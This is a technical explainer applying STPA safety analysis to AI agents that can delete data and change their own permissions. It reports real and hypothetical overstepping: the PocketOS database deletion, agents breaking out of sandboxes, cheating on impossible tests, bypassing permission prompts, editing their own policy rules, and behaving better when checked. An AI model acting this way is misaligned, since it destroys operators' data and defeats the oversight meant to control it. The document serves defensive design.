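The analysis also needs to list unsafe control actions for the other controllers. Of the 22 that Carlucci and colleagues list, 16 belong to the engineer or the oversight team and six to the agent. In the payments example, the engineer might approve a deletion when the volume contains the only copy of current records, or the policy layer might hold a restart while customers cannot pay.

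Some of the links in that list are hard to follow. Carlucci and colleagues link killing a normally working agent to safeguards that do not match the model and to work outside its validated profile, but stopping useful work does not obviously create either hazard. Their list of hazards may lack one for necessary work that does not get done, the counterpart of Hazard E.

### Eight contexts for one deletion

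The entry for a given deletion combines two conditions, and an analyst who picks combinations by instinct may miss others. To avoid this, the analyst chooses the conditions that matter, lists every combination of them in a context table, and decides for each whether the action would be hazardous. Three yes/no conditions produce eight rows.

The conditions need precise definitions for the deletion. The task calls for the deletion if the agent's current work requires the company to lose this volume. The volume counts as holding the only copy if the company has no other copy it could restore in time. The engineer has approved the exact deletion if the approval names this volume and this action, and if the engineer's review could have stopped a bad request.

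| Task calls for it | Only copy | Exact deletion approved | Hazardous? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | No | The company wants the volume gone and could restore it |
| Yes | No | No | No | The company could restore the volume, so the deletion is not high-impact |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The loss is permanent, but the company wants it and an independent check covers it |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes [B, D] | A permanent change takes effect without a check |
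| No | No | Yes | Yes [B, E] | A live service may need the volume, and the approval rests on a need that does not exist |
| No | No | No | Yes [B, E] | A live service may need the volume, and nobody has checked |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes [B, D, E] | The company permanently loses data it may need, despite the approval |
| No | Yes | No | Yes [B, D, E] | The company permanently loses data it may need, and nobody has checked |

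In some rows, the engineer approved a deletion that no task calls for. This can happen when the task changes after the approval. Suppose that at noon the engineer approves deleting an idle volume, and at one o'clock a colleague moves the refund service onto it. The approval still names the right volume, but deleting it at two o'clock would stop refunds.

Five of the eight rows are hazardous, and one constraint covers them all. The agent must not delete a volume unless its task calls for the deletion and either a usable copy exists or the engineer has approved that exact deletion. A simpler rule that required approval for every deletion would delay one harmless deletion, in the second row, and allow two hazardous ones, in the fifth and seventh.

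The constraint is also hard to enforce. The policy layer can look up an approval, and a backup system can report whether a copy exists. But deciding whether the task calls for a deletion usually takes judgement about what the engineer wanted, and the agent's own account may be the only evidence. A deletion that the task does not call for is enough on its own to make four of the rows hazardous.

Each added yes/no condition doubles the number of rows in the table, so ten conditions would produce 1,024 rows. The table also covers only deletions that the agent carries out. Failing to delete becomes hazardous when the disk fills up, but a full disk is not one of the three conditions. The table also omits any condition the analysts did not think of.

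### A production database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took a single call to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.

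Most of what is known comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, and from the agent's explanation afterwards. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about the details the agent gave.

The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes, when it hit a credentials problem. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent tried to solve the problem itself, without being told to delete anything. It used an access token that PocketOS had intended for a limited function but that had broad permissions at Railway. Railway did not ask for confirmation of the deletion, and it kept the backups on the same volume as the live data.

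Rental companies lost reservations and new sign-ups, and Live Science reports that some could not find records for customers arriving to collect their cars. Crane describes a 30-hour timeline, which the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, calls a 30-hour outage.

In STPA's form, the unsafe control action is that the agent gave the delete command when no task called for it and the volume held both the live database and its backups. This matches the last row of the context table, where the task did not call for the deletion, the volume held the only copy and nobody had approved it. The corresponding hazards are B, D and E.

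Techzine reports that a restore point existed but was months old, and that the company could not fully recover its recent data. The Verge reports that the data was eventually recovered. The row's "only copy" condition still holds, because a rental company cannot serve today's customers from a months-old copy, and nobody could count on a later recovery when the agent sent the command.

The same event provides a second entry. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* (2026) includes a report that the agent did not ask for human intervention when it found the credential mismatch. The entry is that the agent did not request approval when its next call would delete the only current copy of the data. If it had asked and waited for an answer, someone could have refused the deletion.

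The OECD summary attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, while Techzine reports the agent's statement that it had made assumptions without verifying them. The entry is the same under either explanation.

The control structure shows what else could have stopped the deletion. The payments agent has a policy layer that can hold a call, but by these accounts nothing checked this command between PocketOS's agent and Railway. Techzine notes that safety rules in prompts and configurations did not work as enforceable controls. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane also blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Crane had contacted lawyers, so he has an interest in that judgement, but the missing confirmation and the location of the backups are facts about the system and do not depend on the agent's account of itself.

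Fitting an incident into the form afterwards is an easy test. Before April, an analyst at PocketOS could have written the same row without knowing that it described the company's own database. To recognise the danger, the analyst would also have needed to know that the backups were on the same volume as the database and that a token within the agent's reach could delete that volume. The Verge reports that the company had not realised the token allowed that kind of access. An analyst filling in the column for what each controller must believe correctly would have had reason to ask about both facts, but could have found the answers only by checking the token's permissions and the backup settings.

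## Loss scenarios: why an unreviewed action turns out unsafe

STPA's fourth step looks for the causes of an unsafe control action, and for ways the same harm could occur even when the controller gives the right command. At PocketOS, either a misread task or an unchecked assumption would have led to the same unsafe control action. A clearer task description might prevent the misreading, but an agent that guesses what a token can delete needs better information about the token.

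### Four classes of scenario

Analysts used to look for scenarios by going around the control loop and asking what might go wrong at each point. Practitioners complained that this felt ad hoc compared with the strict form used for unsafe control actions. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) gives scenarios a strict form too, by dividing them into four classes.

| Class | What happens |
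|---|---|
| Wrong decision | The feedback correctly shows the context, and the controller gives the unsafe command anyway |
| Wrong feedback | The feedback does not adequately show the context, and the controller gives the unsafe command |
| Wrong execution | The controller does not give the unsafe command, but the process receives it |
| Wrong process behaviour | The process does not receive the unsafe command, but it behaves as if it had |

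All four can explain how the payments company loses a volume holding the only copy of transaction records, even though no task calls for deleting it.

An agent can make a wrong decision even when its information is correct. Suppose the on-call engineer asks the agent to free 500 gigabytes by clearing old logs. The agent deletes every expired log volume but frees only 300. The storage service's list correctly shows that the largest remaining volume belongs to the payment service and has no backup. The agent deletes it and meets the target. To find out why a controller would decide this, Thomas has analysts examine its responsibilities, decision rule, process model, interpretation of inputs, current mode and anything else it has been told. Here, one likely cause is the responsibility the agent was given, because the engineer set a target without limiting how the agent could reach it. The resulting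 constraint is that the agent must delete only the volumes its task covers and report any shortfall.

For wrong feedback, suppose the list shows a volume as unused when it is in use. Thomas suggests first assuming that nothing is broken and working out what would make a working sensor give this reading. The Mars Polar Lander's touchdown sensors responded to vibration, so the unfolding of the legs could trigger them. At the payments company, a correctly working list could show the volume as unused if it refreshes every hour and the payment service moved its records to that volume twenty minutes ago. The constraint is that the storage service must check, at the moment of deletion, whether a volume is in use and whether a backup exists.

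In a wrong-execution scenario, the agent correctly orders the deletion of an empty volume on Monday, but the call times out and the agent drops the job. On Tuesday the company puts its transaction records on that volume, and a queue in the storage service then delivers Monday's command. The records are deleted even though the agent's only decision, on Monday, was correct. Thomas includes delayed and out-of-order commands among the causes in this class, along with forged commands and commands from other controllers. The constraint is that a deletion command must expire quickly, and that the storage service must reject it if the volume's contents have changed since the agent sent it.

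An example of wrong process behaviour is a storage service that automatically removes any volume left unused for three days. Suppose the agent disconnects the records volume on Friday for a repair, as its task requires, and the engineer plans to reconnect it on Tuesday. On Monday the service removes the volume, although nobody has sent a delete command. The constraint is that the storage service must not remove the only copy of any data without a valid delete command.

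When the unsafe control action is a withheld command, the execution and process classes instead cover cases where the agent issues the command but it doesn't have its intended effect. For example, the disk is full and the agent orders the deletion of an expired log volume, but a network fault stops the command. Or the command arrives but frees no space because a snapshot still holds the data.

Testing the model on its own could reveal the wrong decision but none of the other three scenarios. Requiring human approval for the agent's delete calls would not catch every scenario either. A reviewer would have been right to approve Monday's command, and the automatic removal involves no call to review.

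Thomas also has analysts look for a remedy as soon as they have the broad scenario, adding detail only where they have not found one. For example, a storage service that keeps every deleted volume recoverable for a month would address all four scenarios above before anyone examined the queue. In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) reports eight years of trials in aviation, nuclear power, cars and software, in which the new approach found overlooked scenarios every time. The approach takes longer to teach, and he is unsure whether it takes longer to carry out. Thomas developed the method himself and gives no counts of what each approach found, so the trials show that the classes are useful but not how much they still miss.

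### Thirty-five types of scenario

Carlucci and colleagues applied the four classes to their coding agent. They had a language model write about 250 scenarios covering their 22 unsafe control actions, roughly three for each combination of action and class. These were too specific to manage, so a separate instance of the model grouped them into 35 general types. Ten types involve wrong decisions, nine wrong feedback, seven wrong execution and nine wrong process behaviour. Carlucci and colleagues treat the types as candidates, since using the model may have skewed which scenarios came up.

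Six of the types are especially relevant to an agent that acts without review.

**Scope misinterpretation** means that the controller interprets the task more broadly or narrowly than the person who set it intended. An agent reads the task too broadly if it counts transaction records as "old logs". Telling the agent to stay within the task does not help, because its actions already fit its own reading of the task. The policy layer needs something it can check, such as a list of the volumes the task covers. Reading the task too narrowly also does harm, for instance if the agent clears one server's logs and leaves the disk that is about to fill.

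**Completion bias** is the controller's tendency, learned in training, to finish a task or start it quickly rather than obey a stop signal or wait for full instructions. The agent that is 200 gigabytes short may have classified the records volume correctly and still deleted it. An engineer could distinguish this from a scope error by asking the agent, before it starts, to list the volumes it is allowed to delete. If the agent leaves the records volume off the list and later deletes it, a clearer task description would not have prevented the deletion.

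A familiar example of **over-trust** is the engineer who approves every request within two seconds. Carlucci and colleagues also link over-trust to unsafe actions by the agent, which makes sense because the agent controls other systems. For example, an agent that has deleted forty volumes with names beginning "tmp", all containing only temporary files, may delete the next such volume without looking inside.

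**Diffusion of responsibility** means that each controller assumes another one is dealing with the problem. At a shift change, the outgoing and incoming engineers may both see an alert about unusual deletions, and each may leave it to the other. Sending the alert to a third person could make this worse. The constraint is that one named controller must respond to each alert, whoever else can see it.

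**Stale feedback** is information that was accurate when the controller received it but is now out of date. The storage service's hourly list and the agent's context window are both sources of it. If the agent reads the list at the start of a three-hour clean-up, that copy stays in its context window alongside newer results. Even if the service refreshed the list every second, the agent could still act on the old copy unless it reread the list before each deletion.

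**Emergent interaction** occurs when an output is safe by itself but harmful in combination with the existing state of the system. For example, an agent saves space by keeping the company's logs for seven days instead of 60, but another program uses those logs once a month to restore missing transactions. A reviewer who looked at either the change or the program alone would find no fault. Carlucci and colleagues trace this type only to the agent's failure to write code when asked, which is a poor fit for a type defined by harmful output. Their list is more dependable as a set of prompts for analysts than as a record of which cause leads to which action.

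### Properties of AI in the control loop

Most of the 35 types could occur in a factory with no AI in it. Barrett and colleagues ask what AI in particular adds. Their table of causal factors connects properties of AI to the points in the control loop where they can cause a loss of control. Analysts can read it from effect to cause when they study one system, or from cause to effect when they want to know what a property such as speed could lead to. The main connections are these:

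| Property of the AI | Where it acts | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| It acts faster than its human controller | The controller's decision rule | The person has to predict what the AI will do instead of reacting |
| It has broader knowledge than its controller | The controller's decision rule | The person's commands may be wrong for the situation |
| It changes through updates or learning | The controller's process model | The person relies on an outdated picture of what the AI can do |
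| Its inner workings are hard to interpret | The feedback | The person sees what the AI did but not why |
| It can pursue goals of its own | The controlled process | It follows only the commands that do not interfere with those goals |

When an agent acts quickly, people have to predict what it will do, and they are poor at predicting a complex AI. If the payments agent deletes a volume every few seconds, the engineer cannot judge each deletion as it happens. They have to decide which volumes are at risk before the clean-up begins.

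An agent with broader knowledge than its human controller may recognise that a command would put the system in a hazardous state, and so decline it. Barrett and colleagues point out that the controller, who lacks this knowledge, may then force the command through and increase the danger. To the engineer, such a refusal looks much like one from an agent with a different goal, so the engineer needs a way to check the agent's reason without relying on its word.

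Barrett and colleagues apply the table to an invented intelligence agency. An AI agent reads the chats of terrorism suspects and flags any that suggest a planned bombing. Human controllers check samples of flagged and unflagged chats, and compare the flags with threats they hear about from other sources. The hazard is an unidentified bomb threat.

Loss scenarios can arise in each part of the loop. The controllers may depend on the agent so heavily that they keep using it despite its errors. An update to the search terms may reach the agent only after suspects have changed their wording. The agent may learn that a required term produces far more false alarms than the staff can handle, and stop flagging it. If the agent can tell which chats people will check, it may behave better in those chats than in others. The payments company would face this problem if its engineer always reviewed the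 first ten refunds of the day.

Barrett and colleagues found the table straightforward to use, but they had written it themselves and did not compare it with other methods. The table also lists "human error" instead of a property of AI in several rows.

### An audit of incidents and evaluations

The scenarios so far are possibilities that analysts worked out on paper. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audits published evidence on 22 incidents and 102 safety evaluations in which agents act over several steps, all from January 2025 to September 2026. "Hazard" in the title has its statistical meaning, the chance that something happens at a given attempt, which differs from its meaning in STPA.

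Bouke divides an agent's run into attempts and gives each attempt one of four possible endings:

- **Approved completion:** the agent finishes the task within its permitted scope.
- **Safe stopping:** the agent declares the task infeasible or hands it to a person, and takes no further action.
- **Scope escape:** an action has an effect outside the permitted scope.
- **Continuation:** none of these has happened, and the agent tries again. This includes attempts to leave the scope that the environment blocked.

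The first three end the run. The chance of escape at one attempt, *e*, is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope multiplied by the chance that the environment lets it take effect, so halving either chance halves *e*. Bouke warns that the two chances are not fully independent, since what an agent tries depends partly on what its environment offers.

If *h* is the chance that the run ends at a given attempt in any of the three ways, and the chances stay constant, the probability of an escape within *K* attempts is

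(*e* / *h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)ᴷ]

Suppose the payments agent has a 4% chance of finishing, a 5% chance of stopping safely and a 1% chance of escaping at each attempt, so that *h* is 10%. The probability of an escape within 20 attempts is 8.8%. If the agent can't finish because the task is impossible within its permissions, that probability rises to 11.8%. If the agent also never stops, it is 18.2%, and with unlimited attempts an escape is certain. Real chances probably change as an agent keeps failing, so the formula is better for comparing situations than for forecasting.

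Bouke coded only incidents with a primary source, meaning a report by the developer, the evaluator or a public body. One auditor used the sources to answer a fixed list of questions, and a second answered the key questions again without seeing the first auditor's answers. They agreed in 86% of incidents on whether several agents had coordinated, in 77% on whether the agent had stopped, and in only 55% on whether the task had been possible within its scope. Most disagreements on the last question were about whether the report supported an answer.

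The audit gives some support to the scenarios about scope and completion. Six incidents involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its scope. According to the reports, the agent carried on in 13 of the 22 incidents instead of stopping or asking for help, and five reports do not cover this. Bouke found only one report that addresses whether the agent had a way to stop. In that incident, which matches wrong execution, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but a misconfiguration kept the abort command from working.

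The strongest figure on impossible tasks comes from an OpenAI evaluation in which agents improvised a message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The figures measure unsanctioned coordination, not break-ins. Agents may also have had more occasions to discuss the hard tasks because they attempted them more often.

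Bouke cites an experiment that provides better evidence about the remedy. ImpossibleBench gives models coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. When GPT-5 was able to flag a task for a person, its cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%. This supports the constraint that the payments agent must be able to report a shortfall, although Bouke notes that the option may have changed the model's behaviour in other ways.

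### What a sample of reported incidents can show

Bouke's most prominent finding is that the environment allowed an effect outside the permitted scope in 20 of the 22 incidents. The other two were experiments whose designers had confined any effect to a sandbox. In 19 incidents, an environment that was supposed to be isolated had open internet access.

An attempt that the environment blocks seldom leads to an incident report, so collections of reports consist mostly of attempts that got through. The 20 incidents therefore don't show that environments fail to stop agents 91% of the time, and Bouke does not use them to estimate how often a boundary holds. Evaluations that count blocked attempts allow such an estimate, and their results differ widely. In one that he cites, a model attempted a prohibited action in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, or about half of the runs with an attempt. In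 another, 23 of 25 runs included an attempt and only three succeeded.

The sample also depends on who investigates and publishes. Twelve of the incidents happened in evaluations and only one in ordinary deployment, probably because evaluators keep detailed logs and a few developers published their findings in the summer of 2026. The PocketOS deletion falls within the audit's dates but is not on its list. The best account of it comes from the customer, and Bouke's rule on primary sources does not cover customers' reports. Such an audit therefore cannot show how often agents overstep in ordinary business use, or whether deletions are more common than break-ins.

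One well-documented incident is enough to show that a scenario is more than a theoretical possibility. Incidents can also show which conditions occurred together. Open internet access, an impossible task and an agent that kept trying appear in the same incidents often enough that an analyst should examine them in combination, even if the rate of each is unknown.

The evaluations could in principle supply the missing rates, but few record what the calculation needs. Of the 102, 87 record whether the agent went out of scope or broke the task's specification, 26 treat safe stopping as a separate result, and only 20 do both. In 79, an agent that ran out of attempts counts the same as one that failed. The other 23 distinguish blocked attempts from successful ones, some of them only in part. The payments company can collect better data about its own agent, because every deletion passes through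 the policy layer. The company has to record both the calls that the policy layer blocked and those it allowed to estimate how often the agent tries to overstep and how often it succeeds.

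## Permission limits and agents that extend their own access

The policy layer's record of blocked and allowed calls is informative only while the payments agent stays within the permissions the company intended. If the agent obtains an administrator's key or edits the policy layer's rules, it can delete a volume without triggering a blocked call.

### Four forms of permission escalation

An agent escalates its permissions when its own action lets it, or a program working for it, do more than the current task requires. This is one cause of Hazard A, in which credentials permit more than the current tasks need. The on-call engineer can also cause Hazard A by assigning a broad role at the start. An agent that requests and receives only the role a new task needs gains access without escalating its permissions.

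| Form | Example | How it can happen without intent |
|---|---|---|
| Using a credential within reach | The agent finds an administrator's key in a log file and deletes a volume with it | The agent's own key has failed and this one works |
| Receiving too broad a role | The agent asks for the storage administrator role to delete one log volume, and the access service grants it | It is the first role in the catalogue that includes deletion |
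| Changing its own limits | The agent edits the policy layer's rules, and deletions no longer need approval | The rules are in a configuration file that the agent is repairing |
| Passing rights to a sub-agent | The agent starts a second agent to read logs and gives it credentials that also allow refunds | New sub-agents receive a copy of all the agent's credentials by default |

None of the four requires intent on the agent's part. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) associates privilege escalation with attackers, as Khoo and colleagues do, but it defines safety broadly enough to also cover harm from ordinary errors.

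The PocketOS agent's use of a token intended for something else is an example of the first form. Carlucci and colleagues cite further cases from AI developers' own documents. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model finding credentials in system files about running programs, getting past permission prompts by simulating keystrokes, and editing a running tool server. OpenAI has flagged agents that called other instances of the same model to get around restrictions. These cases show that agents find such routes, but not how often. On requests for broader roles, Apollo Research warns that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions.

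### Modelling grant, narrow and revoke

Escalation is unusual among unsafe actions because it changes the control structure. The diagram drawn in STPA's second step shows the access service and the policy layer constraining the agent. Once the agent can edit the policy layer's rules, it has a control action over its own constraint, so the diagram and any conclusions that relied on it are wrong. The policy layer could pass every test of whether it holds unapproved deletions, then stop holding them after the agent changes a line in the rules.

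Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), illustrate the problem with a user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could ever read a file, someone must check whether he has access now, but also whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who may make that change, and so on. For an agent, this chain has to end with a controller the agent cannot command.

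The remedy in STPA is to add three control actions to the diagram. "Grant" gives the agent a role, "narrow" reduces what a role covers, and "revoke" takes the role away. At the payments company, the access service issues all three under rules the operations manager sets, and the agent can only request them.

Carlucci and colleagues use a single action, "change permissions", which belongs to the software engineer. They find it unsafe to leave excess permissions in place, to change permissions that were appropriate, or to make the change only after the task is complete. Separate "grant" and "revoke" actions make the analysis clearer, because failing to grant access can stop payments, while failing to revoke it leaves the agent with too much access. Hazard E is that the payment service cannot complete customers' payments. The unsafe control actions for "revoke" include the following.

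| Type | Revoke |
|---|---|
| Withheld | The access service does not revoke the deletion role when the clean-up is over and the agent has moved on to another task [A] |
| Given | The access service revokes a role when the agent is halfway through moving live transaction records and nobody else is available to finish [E] |
| Mistimed | The access service revokes an administrator role after the agent has used it to create a new key [A]; the access service revokes the old role before the new one works, when the payment service needs a restart [E] |
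| Kept up for the wrong time | The access service stops a revocation when only some of the storage servers have received it [A]; the access service keeps a role suspended after an investigation has cleared the agent and the payment service needs repair [E] |

Half of these entries lead to Hazard E, so an access service that revokes roles at the slightest doubt is unsafe too.

Several of the loss scenarios that Carlucci and colleagues list could explain why an engineer doesn't revoke an agent's role. The engineer may know that the role should be revoked but expect trouble for interrupting the work, or the agent's roles may not appear on the screen the engineer normally uses. Exceptions also accumulate over months, each reasonable when it was made. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that auditors track the number and age of these exceptions.

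A role that expires unless someone renews it removes much of this problem. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that systems deny access by default, because a mistake then tends to produce a refusal, which people notice quickly. If the engineer forgets to renew a role, the agent's next call fails and someone finds out, whereas a forgotten permanent role may go unnoticed until the agent misuses it.

### Excess access after the role has gone

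Carlucci and colleagues state the constraint on excess permissions at three levels. The first two, which match the constraints for Hazard A, are to keep permissions to the minimum and to remove any excess before the agent can use it. If the agent has used the excess and caused losses, the third requires the system to detect the unauthorised actions, return the agent to minimum permissions, and undo the changes. This includes revoking credentials derived from the excess access, removing accounts or services the agent created, and restoring settings it modified.

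The third level matters because revoking a role does not remove what the agent created with it. If the payments agent held an administrator role for ten minutes and created a key, the key may work for years. The access service should therefore record every credential, account and setting the agent creates or changes under each granted role.

As written, the levels leave a gap, because the second applies before the agent uses its excess access and the third applies only once losses have occurred. Neither covers an agent that has created a spare key but done no damage. The payments company should start the clean-up as soon as the agent has used excess access, even if no losses have occurred.

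A revocation can also fail completely while appearing to succeed. In one of Carlucci and colleagues' scenarios, the controller updates the policy, but the agent keeps its old powers through a cached credential issued before the change. Suppose the access service gives the payments agent a twelve-hour deletion token at noon. The task ends at one o'clock, and the access service revokes the role. At two, the agent sends a delete command with the old token. The storage service checks only that the token is genuine and unexpired, so it deletes the volume. In STPA's terms, this is wrong execution, and it leaves the access service with a wrong process model, because its records show no deletion role for an agent that can still delete.

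Saltzer and Schroeder require a system to check every access for authority, and to update any saved result when the authority changes. The storage service could check every call with the access service, but then an outage of the access service would stop all storage work. Short-lived tokens are a compromise, but with a fifteen-minute token, an agent that makes one call every ten seconds could still make 90 calls after a revocation. That may be tolerable for reading logs but not for deleting volumes, so the storage service should check each deletion with the access service and accept short-lived tokens for other calls. After each revocation, the access service should also try the old token and confirm that the storage service rejects it.

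### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The first level of the constraint restates the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in the same paper. The principle is that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. The developers of a payroll program can list the files it needs, but the payments agent chooses its steps as it works, so nobody knows in advance the exact minimum access it needs. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) observes that most current controls assume AI systems that are short-lived, narrowly scoped or supervised by a person. For a long-running agent, the practical approach is to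 start with few permissions and add others when a task needs them.

Even a program with few privileges can use one of them for someone who shouldn't have it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it stored usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

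The user had no right to change that file, and the code that wrote the output was correct until someone gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory. Hardy traces the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority. It used the user's authority to write debugging output and the company's to write statistics, but it had no way to indicate which one it was using.

The payments agent could make the same mistake. Suppose a support worker who isn't allowed to delete storage asks the agent to clear a volume called "support-old". The agent has a deletion role for another task, so the storage service accepts the command. The worker has in effect used the agent's permission, perhaps without knowing that it was needed.

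Hardy's solution is the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. With capabilities, a Tymshare user would have had to give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and would have had no ticket for the billing file. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control. The security vendor Semgrep recommends capabilities for AI agents in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) because it expects agents to multiply the number of confused deputies.

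Tickets help less if the agent holds many at once, because it can still choose the wrong one. The scaffold should therefore supply only the tickets for the current request. Hardy also warns that some systems added capabilities to their existing mechanisms and got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages.

### Whether a right can leak

A company may want proof that its agent can never obtain a certain permission. Checking each rule separately can't provide this, because the agent may be able to obtain the permission through a sequence of permitted steps. Suppose no rule allows the payments agent to delete records without approval, but the agent may start sub-agents, a deployment tool gives every new sub-agent a deployer role, and deployers may edit the policy layer's rules. The agent could then start a sub-agent that edits the rules to let the agent delete records without approval.

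*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents permissions as a matrix with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that did not have it. Before asking whether a right can leak, the analyst removes the subjects trusted to hand it out, since otherwise the answer would trivially be yes.

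Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every system and starting matrix. They showed how to build a permission system that imitates any given Turing machine, a simple abstract computer. Subjects stand for the cells of the machine's tape, rights stand for the symbols on it and the machine's current state, and each command carries out one move. A chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could predict every leak could therefore also predict whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which was already known to be impossible.

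An algorithm can answer the question for some restricted systems. One exists if each command makes only one change to the matrix, although Harrison and colleagues consider such systems unrealistic. One also exists if no command can create anything, but it may take impractically long. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* mentions a system, published by Jones, Lipton and Snyder in the same year, for which the checking time grows only in proportion to the system's size. However, Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes that the question remains undecidable in the monotonic case, where commands can add rights but never remove them.

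Thirty years later, Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the paper, but neither overturns the main result. They also questioned its definition of a leak, under which a right leaks even if someone withdraws it and later gives it back to the same subject. They proved that whether a right can leak is still undecidable when gaining a right counts as a leak only if the right was missing from that cell at the start.

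The result does not prevent the payments company from checking its own system. Harrison and colleagues conclude only that designers must work with restricted or individual cases. The company should therefore choose a permission system simple enough to check, for example one with these rules:

- The access service grants the agent only roles from a fixed list.
- No role on the list allows its holder to create roles or credentials, grant permissions, or change the list or the policy layer's rules.
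- A sub-agent can hold only permissions that its parent holds, and loses them when the parent does.

Under these rules, the agent has the most power when it holds every role on the list at once. The company can write down all the permissions those roles give together. If changing the refund limit is not one of them, no sequence of requests can obtain it, because requests only add roles from the list and no role can alter the list. But the proof covers only the permissions the company has recorded. An administrator's key in a log file would give the agent an unrecorded permission, so the company also has to search everything the agent can read for stray credentials.

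### Controls and their cost in interrupted work

The analysis so far supports three controls: short-lived credentials limited to one task, a grant authority separate from the agent, and no write access to the agent's own policy. Published practice partly covers these controls. Carlucci and colleagues collected safeguards from AI developers, including limited session lengths for privileged accounts and authorisation by several parties for access to the most sensitive assets. Apollo Research recommends the minimum permissions for each task, and asks organisations to weigh the benefit of any extra permission against the reduction in human oversight.

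Write access is the hardest of these permissions to remove from a coding agent. OpenAI acknowledges that its internal coding agents can inspect the code of their safeguards and could try to modify it. If that code is in the same repository as the agent's ordinary work, a routine edit can change it. The company can move the code to a repository where the agent has no write access, but people then have to maintain it themselves.

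All three controls interrupt work. Saltzer and Schroeder note that when someone is using a file, waiting for them to finish before revoking access may be unacceptable, but revoking it immediately may severely disrupt their work. The access service can revoke a payments agent's read role at once, but it should normally let a half-finished transfer of records reach a safe stopping point.

Short-lived credentials also need frequent renewal. A three-hour clean-up needs twelve fifteen-minute credentials. If the engineer had to approve each one, they would soon ask for a role that lasts all night. The access service can instead renew the same permissions automatically while the task remains open, and treat only a request for wider permissions as a new grant.

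Permission limits that are too tight can create the danger they are meant to prevent. Carlucci and colleagues include a scenario in which a blocked agent finds another path that may defeat built-in safety controls. PocketOS's agent also ran into a credentials problem before it used the broader token. A refusal should therefore include instructions for how the agent can report that it cannot continue.

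### The payments agent's role requests

Suppose the engineer opens a task to clear expired logs, and the task record lists eleven volumes. The agent asks for the storage administrator role. The access service checks the company's record of the task instead of relying on the agent's description, and grants permission to delete those eleven volumes. The permission lasts fifteen minutes and can be renewed while the task is open.

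Deleting the eleven volumes frees too little space, so the agent requests permission to delete any volume. The access service denies the request because no role on its list allows this. The agent reports the shortfall to the engineer, who can add volumes to the task through an approval gate. The agent then starts a sub-agent to find out what is filling the disk, and the sub-agent receives permission only to read logs.

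In one of those logs, the sub-agent finds an administrator's key. The company's policy layer attaches the credentials to every call, so neither agent needs to handle keys. It blocks any call that already contains a key and alerts the engineer, who cancels the exposed key. This safeguard works only if the agents have no other network route to the storage service.

When the engineer closes the task, the access service revokes the deletion permission, confirms that the storage service refuses the old credential, and checks for anything the agents created. The agent retains permission to restart the payment service because keeping payments running is a standing task. Its operational envelope still limits when it may restart the service. If the agent had to request this permission during an outage that also took down the access service, customers would be unable to pay until a person intervened.

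## Approval gates

An approval gate is a point where the system holds an action until an authorised reviewer, separate from the agent, permits it. At the payments company, the policy layer holds the agent's call and the on-call engineer reviews it. When the clean-up frees too little space, the agent asks the engineer to add more volumes to its task. From then on, the safety of the transaction records depends partly on how carefully the engineer reads the request.

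### Gates, notifications and logs

*Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four tiers by their stakes and how hard they are to reverse. The agent takes routine actions with only a log entry. It also goes ahead with medium-stakes actions, but a person is notified and has some time to revoke them. High-stakes or hard-to-reverse actions need explicit approval first. Catastrophic actions are prohibited unless several people authorise them.

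A gated action stays on hold until someone approves it, whereas a notified action goes ahead even if nobody responds. A notification is enough for a £40 refund if the engineer has an hour to cancel it before the money leaves, but not for deleting the only copy of a volume, because the harm is complete before anyone reads the message. The company can use logs and later reviews to find and repair damage, but not to prevent the action.

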